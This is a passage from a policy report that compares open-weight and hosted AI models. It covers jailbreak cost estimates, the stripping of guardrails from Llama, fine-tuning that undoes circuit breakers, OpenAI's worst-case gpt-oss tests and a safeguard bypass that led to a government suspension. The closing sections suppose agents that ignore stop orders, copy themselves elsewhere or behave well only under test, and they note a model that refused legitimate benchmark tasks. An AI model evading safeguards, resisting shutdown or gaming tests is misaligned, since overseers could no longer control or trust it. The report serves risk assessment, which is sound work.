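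FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that finding a universal one would cost under $300 for each model. For Grok, finding one that worked in every subject cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000.

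The $14,000 is the cost of one kind of automated search, and a skilled person may need much less. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the seven hours that the UK institute's experts spent on the better-defended system come to $1,400. The two tests covered different models, so this does not show that anyone could defeat Fable 5 for that price. But FAR.AI found that an expert attacker could produce about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models, and it deliberately left some attacks out of its test. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The low figures, such as $58, may understate the cost to an opportunist, who does not have FAR.AI's software.

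On this evidence, the best hosted safeguards probably stop most casual misuse, but a determined expert can still defeat them. The invented shares of 5% for opportunists and 50% for skilled groups are therefore plausible when the model and the subject are both well defended. When defenses are weak, both shares could come close to those for open weights.

The weaker models also reduce the value of the stronger ones' safeguards, because attackers can use the weaker models instead. If Grok 4.5 can do what an attacker needs, Fable 5's refusal delays him somewhat and costs him perhaps $58. Safeguards therefore matter most on a model that is much more capable than its rivals.

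### Hosting without control

The Chinese company Z.ai hosts its open-weight model GLM-5.2 for customers but seems to have used very little of the control that hosting offers. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested the model through Z.ai's own API, where the company could have filtered or refused the tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber operations and dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's hosted model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of its benchmarks.

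Neither result measures harm. Many people who ask for help with such tasks are researchers and defenders, and Opus 4.7's refusals would presumably have blocked them too. Z.ai also had less reason to refuse than Anthropic did, because anyone it turned away could get the same model from another host. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, but may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

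SaferAI's result still matters for comparing open release with hosted access. Under the framework discussed earlier, which Z.ai helped write, reviewers judge a hosted model as the provider runs it. By that standard, customers of the hosted GLM-5.2 could get the help SaferAI asked for without removing any safeguards. Hosting's only remaining advantages were those that apply after the model answers, such as logs, bans and withdrawal.

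Z.ai exercised more control over its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it limited access to selected security partners and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. Z.ai could have restricted access to GLM-5.2 in the same way but chose not to.

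Providers that keep their weights secret can still be permissive. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to write persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of the extreme requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of the persuasion requests without a jailbreak. Google had fixed problems of this kind in Gemini 2.5 Pro after hearing from FAR.AI, so a provider can lose a safeguard when it moves to a new model.

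Experts at the UK AI Security Institute defeated the safeguards on open-weight models much faster than those on well-defended hosted models. However, they needed about as little time for some hosted models, and for some subjects on otherwise well-defended models, as they did for open-weight models. Safeguards also do not automatically improve as models become more capable. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences.

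### Fine-tuning and resale

A provider that sells fine-tuning gives up some control over the model itself, and customers can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite evidence that training on harmless examples can do this. A business that only wants the model to write in its house style may therefore unknowingly make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

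Toh and Jain argue that hosting is still much safer here than open weights, because a provider can detect the altered version and revoke it. That is true if the provider checks for altered versions. Inspecting the customer's examples is not enough, since innocent examples can do damage too. The provider also has to test the altered model before the customer can use it, and keep running its separate filters on requests and answers. Shevlane expected providers to vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds, which would be difficult for a service with thousands of customers.

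When customers resell access, the provider knows less about who is using the model. Many API customers are businesses that build the model into products for other people. Shevlane saw an advantage in this, because such products can be narrow. A chatbot that answers only mathematics questions is of little use to a fraudster, and the provider can monitor requests for signs that the product has become broader. But a business can also resell general access to the model. The provider then sees requests from thousands of people mixed together in one account. It has checked only the reseller's identity, it may be unable to tell which requests come from the same person, and banning the account cuts off everyone who uses it.

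The provider can fix some of this by contract, requiring resellers to check their customers, attach a code for each user to every request and enforce bans. People who secretly resell bought or stolen accounts will do none of these things. Filters are less affected by resale because they check the text of requests and answers, regardless of who the user is.

### What the provider has to do

FAR.AI maintains that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack that another developer already defends against. It has turned those defences into a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, a set of attacks that any leading model should withstand. If FAR.AI is right, a provider with weak safeguards can strengthen them without waiting for new research, by paying for filters, the computing power to run them and people to deal with what they flag. The provider also needs to extend the filters beyond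 biology to subjects where strictness will drive away more customers.

The provider has to test the version that customers use. The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 led to updates, but the institute could not check the final version. Gemini 3 Pro shows that an older model's results do little to predict its successor's. Every new model or large change to the safeguards needs another test, preferably by outsiders who use the same attacks on competing models.

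Testers will keep finding jailbreaks, so a provider also needs a way to decide which ones to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale rates each jailbreak from zero to three on four questions: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it covers, and how easy it is to use and to find. The gain in capability matters most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if the attacker could do as well with existing tools. The same jailbreak will score lower as other tools improve, so the scale has the moving baseline that critics object to in marginal risk. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on the draft.

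To enforce bans, the provider has to keep records long enough to connect one person's requests, although some customers will want it to keep nothing. It has to make new accounts hard enough to open that banned users can't easily return, and someone has to have the authority to close a profitable account or withdraw a popular model. A small company or university laboratory may be unable to do all this. Shevlane proposed a shared hosting service for such developers, with its own experts to decide which capabilities each user should get.

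## What protection is left once weights are published?

A downloaded copy runs without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The developer can publish a version that fixes a fault, but users have to choose to install it, and anyone exploiting the fault will keep the old one.

The developer also can no longer label what the model produces. A company that hosts an image generator can put a hidden mark in every picture so that newspapers and social networks can later recognise the picture as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the weights themselves can leave the mark out, or train it away if the developer built it into the weights.

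The remaining protections are the licence, the cost of hardware, the controls set by whoever hosts a copy, the model's trained refusals, and any gaps in its knowledge. Most of these stop careless or casual users far better than determined ones.

### Licences, hardware and hosts

A licence can forbid harmful uses, and a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably comply. But a fraudster already breaking the criminal law has little reason to comply, and the developer can't see him break the terms. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that restrictions on use often get lost when people alter a model and upload the new version.

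Hardware costs protect only the largest models. Kimi K3 needs a server with at least eleven expensive chips, but the larger of OpenAI's two open models fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

People who use an open model through a hosting company are subject to that company's filters and bans, if it has any. OpenAI warns that businesses using gpt-oss may have to add safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products. Websites that distribute weights can check who is downloading them and remove dangerous altered versions. Tse and colleagues consider these websites and the businesses that run the models the main remaining points of control. Neither can control how someone uses a model once that person has a copy of the weights and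 a machine to run it on.

### How quickly refusals come off

In May 2026, Financial Times reporters used free software to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), which republished the findings. The model then answered requests on subjects it had previously refused. Altered models that the Financial Times tested with Alice, an AI safety group, responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own carefully before release, according to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*. Meta declined to comment.

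The next user may not need to spend the ten minutes, because people publish the altered models. The software's creator told the Financial Times that users had made more than 3,500 of them, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Those figures are his own, and one person can account for many downloads. Many downloaders presumably want the models for fiction, or for legitimate work that the original refuses too readily. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss alone have appeared since its release.

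The newspaper's test shows that people can easily obtain a model that complies, but not that its answers were correct or that a novice could have used them to do harm. In the formula for expected harm, the test is evidence about the share of actors who obtain the capability, and much weaker evidence about their added chance of success. That added chance depends on what the model can do when it stops refusing. Removing a weak model's safeguards adds very little dangerous ability, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the increase is greater for larger models.

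Removable refusals can still reduce casual misuse. Most people use a model without modifying it, and someone who asks for something harmful on impulse may give up after a refusal. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on an open model also gets the refusals without extra work. Tse and colleagues argue similarly that filters published alongside the weights are useful even though anyone can switch them off, because they help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers something to build on.

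In the invented example of opportunists and skilled groups, 600 of the 1,000 opportunists obtained the capability with open weights and caused $6 million in expected harm a year. If refusals put off 200 of those 600, the harm from opportunists would fall by a third, to $4 million. But the total would fall only from $206 million to $204 million, because the skilled groups would remove the refusals. Refusals therefore help much more against misuse that many people commit casually, such as making sexual images of acquaintances, than against attacks that only skilled groups can carry out. The benefit against casual misuse shrinks as copies with the refusals already removed become easier to find.

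### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusal training leaves most of the model's underlying ability in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing the safeguard nearly as much work as training the model again.

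One such method, circuit breaking, changes how the model processes harmful text internally. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. Let *h* be the original model's list for a passage and *h′* the list after the new training. For harmless passages, the training keeps *h′* close to *h*, so the model works as before. For harmful passages, it pushes *h′* toward a right angle with *h* (*h* · *h′* = 0). This is meant to scramble the information that later layers would need to give a useful answer. Developers can add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the activations during training to provoke harmful answers and teach the model to resist the disturbance.

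So far these safeguards have not lasted. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing methods with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). In their own tests, circuit breaking worked well while the weights stayed unchanged, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text quickly made it ineffective. A business that adapted the model for its own work could destroy the safeguard by accident. The researchers left out another well-known method, partly because earlier tests had found that it damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

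Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model have done no better. Tse and colleagues cite findings that these "unlearning" methods hide knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. They also warn that the usual evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Özcan and colleagues reasonably think it is far too early to dismiss this research, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model today cannot rely on unlearning.

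Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model that the developer could withhold at release. Others propose encrypting the weights so that they run only on hardware with an authorised key. According to Tse and colleagues, confining abilities has worked only at small scale, and nobody has demonstrated the encryption method on a frontier model. Encryption would also remove much of what distinguishes open weights, because users would again need permission to run the model.

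### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker who removes a model's refusals cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on versions without material related to biological threats.

They filtered the text in two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of words associated with dangerous biology, and passed more than 90% of them without further checks. A small AI model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of documents in the main phase of training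 and slightly more in the final phase.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model could beat chance without knowing the biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

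O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the kind of text they had removed, as an attacker might. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either. The filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and removing so much text may have had effects that standard tests miss.

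An attacker who can afford 10,000 training steps can probably afford more. Each attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost very little, but they expect attackers to struggle to get good training material. The public biology dataset and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. This could put the attack beyond a lone amateur, though a well-funded group could pay for it.

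An attacker can also supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find what it never learned. The researchers argue that the model would add little, because a person who can find the papers could also read them without it. This is less convincing for a novice, who may find the right paper and still need someone to explain it. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

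Replacing true information with false information gave no better protection than filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite biology papers with errors and mixed these into the training text, hoping that models trained on it would learn the wrong facts. The altered papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

Removing only part of the material may also achieve little. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, compared gpt-oss with the company's closed model o4-mini. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The two models had similar general ability, and after both were trained not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology. This suggests that a model can learn a subject from half of a large body of text,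 though the comparison does not measure the effect of OpenAI's separate filter for harmful content.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the training text. It has worked poorly against general tendencies, such as producing offensive text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from many sources. Dangerous biology fits the first description well because few documents deal with how to make a pathogen more infectious.

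They did not test hacking, but the same reasoning suggests that filtering would work less well there. Finding security flaws requires understanding how programs work, which a model learns from the same ordinary code that makes it useful to programmers. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but a model that can find flaws for a programmer to repair could still find them for an attacker.

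When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss on hacking tasks, most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. Better training for ordinary office or programming work should fix many of these weaknesses, and would also make the model better at hacking. This suggests that a developer who wants to publish a model with weak hacking skills may have to accept one that is also weaker at programming.

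### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Tests of an open model as released may underestimate its danger, because attackers can train it further on a harmful task. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make the most dangerous version of it they could.

They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version in biology, with access to the web, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

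They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, for biology, with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had got past the hosted model's safeguards.

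| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Worst-case gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
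| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Zhang reports that gpt-oss was just behind on practical laboratory knowledge, rather than one point ahead, but either way the models were about level.

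Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. On the long written questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The worst-case version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching a copy of public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably could not.

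OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the worst-case versions of gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in biology or hacking. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model with no special training came close to the worst-case gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that publication might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was already available, and OpenAI published the weights.

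The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the team gave no harmful training to the rival models, which might also have improved. Its other weaknesses make gpt-oss look safer. The training data was limited and the software around the model was simple. An attacker with better tools, or one who trained the model on the material OpenAI had filtered out, might get more from it, and people can keep improving those tools for years after the weights are public. The results are therefore a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve. Most of the tests also asked about isolated steps, so they could not show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

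Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model by its own shifting standards, without external oversight. This is partly fair, because OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision itself. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run the outside tests, and other experts commented on the method. OpenAI also at least gave outsiders a result they could criticise. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting a comparable test.

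The test is less useful once an open model reaches High. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues, and say that keeping releases safe will probably require new methods. They mention better ways to stop harmful fine-tuning, though existing ones have not held up, and stronger defences in society. A developer with neither would have to keep the model hosted, or publish it knowing that some attackers could get substantial help from it.

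### Copies that nobody can switch off

A model can also do harm that its user never intended. For example, a company might let an AI agent manage its computers, and the agent might carry on with a task after staff tell it to stop. Safety researchers call this a loss of control if people cannot bring the system back under their direction.

If a hosted model starts to behave this way, the provider can stop every instance on its servers, whereas each operator of a downloaded model can switch off only the copies on their own machines. That is enough to stop one faulty agent if the operator notices it and still controls the machine. It works poorly when the fault is in the model itself, because thousands of operators would have to learn of the problem and act separately. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, the same flaw can cause failures in all of them,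 and nobody can make every business install the correction.

Switching off one copy of an agent may also not end the problem if the agent has started another elsewhere. Published weights would make copying easier because the agent could download them, whereas a hosted model would first have to get its own weights out of the provider's systems. The agent would still need a suitable machine. The smaller gpt-oss model could run on many ordinary computers, but Kimi K3 would need a server that few organisations own, and the server's owner would probably notice the extra load.

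Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping a model proprietary. A closed model can also escape its developer's control, perhaps during internal testing with access to valuable systems. The developer's ability to shut it down helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the model has not already copied itself elsewhere. But the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because developers cannot observe how people use downloaded copies. Even if open models fail no more often, their failures are harder to correct everywhere at once.

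Testing before release is therefore especially important for open models, but it is becoming harder. According to Tse and colleagues, frontier models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so a model might behave well in the test and differently later. Fine-tuning could also weaken a model's training to obey an instruction to stop, just as it weakens refusals. After publication, the operator has to watch for such changes. Operators of OpenAI's gpt-oss can see the full reasoning the model writes before it answers. A careful company could have a second program check that reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI has no way of knowing whether anyone does.

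## What are the benefits of open weights, and what does restriction cost?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. Other people can then run the model privately, modify it, study it and buy access to it from competing hosts, and nobody can take their copies away. Some of these benefits require having the weights, but a hosting provider could choose to offer others. Researchers have good figures on downloads and prices, but very few on how much the model helps the patients, speakers of minor languages and small businesses that are supposed to benefit.

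### How much people use open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face. Its data grew out of a campaign for more investment in open models, but the counts come from public records.

| Developer's home | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
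| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |
| All three | 339 million | 2.04 billion | 6 times |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million downloads, nearly half of the total. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, though. An automated software test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that serves a million customers may download its model only once.

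The best public data on actual use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of open and closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that open models handled about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 and earned about 4% of the revenue. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a later, undated post by an investor, Tunguz, puts their share of tokens at 69%. If the ratio of open to closed prices were the same as in 2025, open models would still earn only about 22% of the revenue. OpenRouter carries roughly 1% of the market or less and attracts developers who like to switch models, so we can't infer much from either share about companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

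### Private use

Running a model locally keeps the user's data private, and Tse and colleagues add that local models work where internet access is unreliable. About three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's count were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, many of which can run on a good laptop. Nobody knows how many people run them locally, and Nagle and Yue consider this nearly impossible to measure.

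Nagle and Yue have also met organisations that avoid open models for fear of exposing their data, or that think foreign agents could intercept queries to a foreign model running on local machines. But prompts go to whoever hosts the model, which need not be its developer. A German company that runs a Qwen model on its own server doesn't send prompts to Alibaba, though it would send them to China if it used a Chinese host.

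When a provider keeps records to catch misuse, its customers lose some privacy. Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic has since promised to tell the American government about significant patterns of misuse. Most honest customers will presumably never appear in such a report, but they have to trust Anthropic to tell them apart from attackers. Some customers aren't allowed to share their data at all. A developer could install a closed model on such a customer's own machines under contract, but it would then risk theft of the weights, and it would probably do this only for large customers.

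### Adaptation to neglected languages and fields

A company selling a hosted model has little to gain from improving it in a language with few paying customers. With open weights, a university or a group of speakers can collect texts and fine-tune the model themselves. Tse and colleagues list serving such languages among the benefits of openness, along with meeting regional needs and supporting specialised professional work, but their list includes no measurements.

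Lambert and Brand found that 69% of the new fine-tunes and other adaptations on Hugging Face in February 2026 were based on Qwen. Meta's Llama had fallen to 11%, from 44% in August 2024. The count excludes copies that people have only repackaged to run on home computers, and models with five or fewer downloads. It doesn't record what the adaptations are for, so it can't show whether speakers of neglected languages have gained much.

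Hosted fine-tuning could serve many of the same groups if they can afford it and the provider offers enough control. But if the provider retires the original model, they have to repeat their fine-tuning on another. A group with its own copy can keep using it as long as it has a computer that can run it.

### Research

Open weights let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which a hosted provider can match only by keeping old versions available for years. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually can't repeat the training, because most developers of open models don't release the training data and code.

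Open models are common in research on language models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that they made up 59% of the model families used in papers that covered more than one family. Those papers often compare as many models as possible, so papers that use a single family are better evidence of what researchers prefer. Qwen appeared in 22% of single-family papers and accounted for half of their open-weight choices, which implies that about 44% of them used an open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in under 1%. Researchers may choose open models because they cost little to run, so these figures don't show that anyone has repeated the experiments.

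Some safety research needs access to a model's internals. To test circuit breaking, O'Brien and colleagues had to change the model's activations and then fine-tune its weights, which they could not have done through an ordinary API that returns only answers.

A provider could supply much of this access without publishing the weights. It could run researchers' programs on its own servers, show them the activations and let them fine-tune a copy under supervision. Researchers could then also study closed frontier models, which may behave differently from the open ones they can download. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the American government early access to some new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. But the company chooses who takes part in such schemes, so a researcher who suspects that its safety claims are false may find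 it hard to get an invitation.

### Prices, and the $24.8 billion estimate

Anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open model, while only the owner and its licensed partners can sell access to a closed one. Nagle and Yue give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which 16 companies offered through OpenRouter in 2025, each free to set its own price. Five services sold access to Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, all at the same price. That summer, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

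Competition probably explains only part of this gap. The hosts of an open model don't have to recover what it cost to train, and the closed models were somewhat better on average, with open models scoring about 90% as high on a difficult science test. Among the open models, those with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.23).

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much users could save by switching from closed to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they checked whether each closed model in use had an open alternative that cost less and scored higher on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. If it did, they assumed all of the closed model's use moved to the alternative and multiplied the number of tokens by the difference in price. If it didn't, they assumed no one switched. For example, OpenAI's closed model GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per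 million input tokens. A large open Qwen model scored higher in science and programming and cost $0.18, so moving a billion input tokens to it would save $1,820.

They repeated the exercise with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing between several suitable open models. The savings ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%. To estimate savings across the whole market, they projected that businesses would spend $35.1 billion on access to models through APIs in 2025. They based this projection on an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which drew on a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies. Saving 70.6% of that spending would come to $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market and the savings rate give savings between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

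The calculation assumes that users care only about price and test scores. A bank may reasonably pay more for a supplier it can sue, or for a model that works with the instructions its staff have already written. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, many recent improvements in closed models also don't seem to show up on public benchmarks. Nagle and Yue describe the figure as the value users implicitly place on everything the two researchers could not observe. Some of it may come from habit or ignorance, but their data don't show how much.

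The estimate also holds the supply of models fixed. If closed developers lost most of their revenue, they would have less money to train new models, and open developers who learn from those models might slow down too. Users could also get some of the savings without open weights, by switching to a newer and cheaper closed model.

A less publicised calculation in the same study is a better measure of how much money open models already save. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models did not exist and their users had to move to the cheapest closed model of at least equal ability, the extra cost across the market would be between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. That is 20 to 70 times smaller than the headline figure. The estimate leaves out local use, fine-tuned models and any pressure that open models put on closed developers' prices, so the full benefit is probably larger. Nagle works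 for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, as well as for MIT, but the study reports the smaller figure as openly as the headline one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers of a hosted model can lose access to it without warning. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for work on cyber defence. On 12 June, the American government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

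An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Lawyers pointed out in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that the government did not publish the order or give its reasons at the time. They thought the most likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence.

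Other accounts make the immediate cause fairly clear. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says CNN also identified Amazon as the source. There may have been other reasons. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports warnings from other companies and American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

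Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the claim.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 from 26 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests.

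Customers lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over the best model they could still use, and they had the trouble of switching. For many the loss was probably modest, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The same order would do far more damage if it covered a model that hospitals had built into their work over two years.

Open weights would have protected customers against this order, since the order could not have switched off copies on their own machines. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, hosting would have let them stop its use within days of release. Much of the criticism concerned how the government used its power. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

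### Concentration of power and dependence

A customer can guard against one company's failure by paying two suppliers. This gives less protection against government action, because one government may have authority over both. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its coming GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved. Semafor found that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. They could reduce that dependence by keeping copies of open models or, at far greater cost, by funding their own.

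The few companies that host the leading models also decide what the models refuse to do, which customers to accept and how much to charge. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic took about 62% of the money that the ten leading developers earned through OpenRouter. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert expects the frontier companies to form an oligopoly like today's cloud-computing market, but thinks open models will support more business in total, spread over many firms.

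High prices can keep people from using AI as effectively as a government order. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America fewer than 10% of people use AI, while in some countries more than half do. Cheaper hosting should help, but poor internet connections and weak performance in local languages may matter as much as price. The largest open models also need hardware that few organisations in any country can afford.

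Open models also have a dominant supplier, Alibaba, which could stop publishing new versions of Qwen at any time. But Qwen's users depend on their supplier less than customers of a hosted model do, because they could keep using the versions they have while they looked for a replacement.

### Why companies publish weights

Training a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is not obvious why a company would give one away. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses Hugging Face data to analyze this choice, assuming that owners first decide how open to make their models and other developers then decide which one to build on. The paper estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so companies must be expecting gains later.

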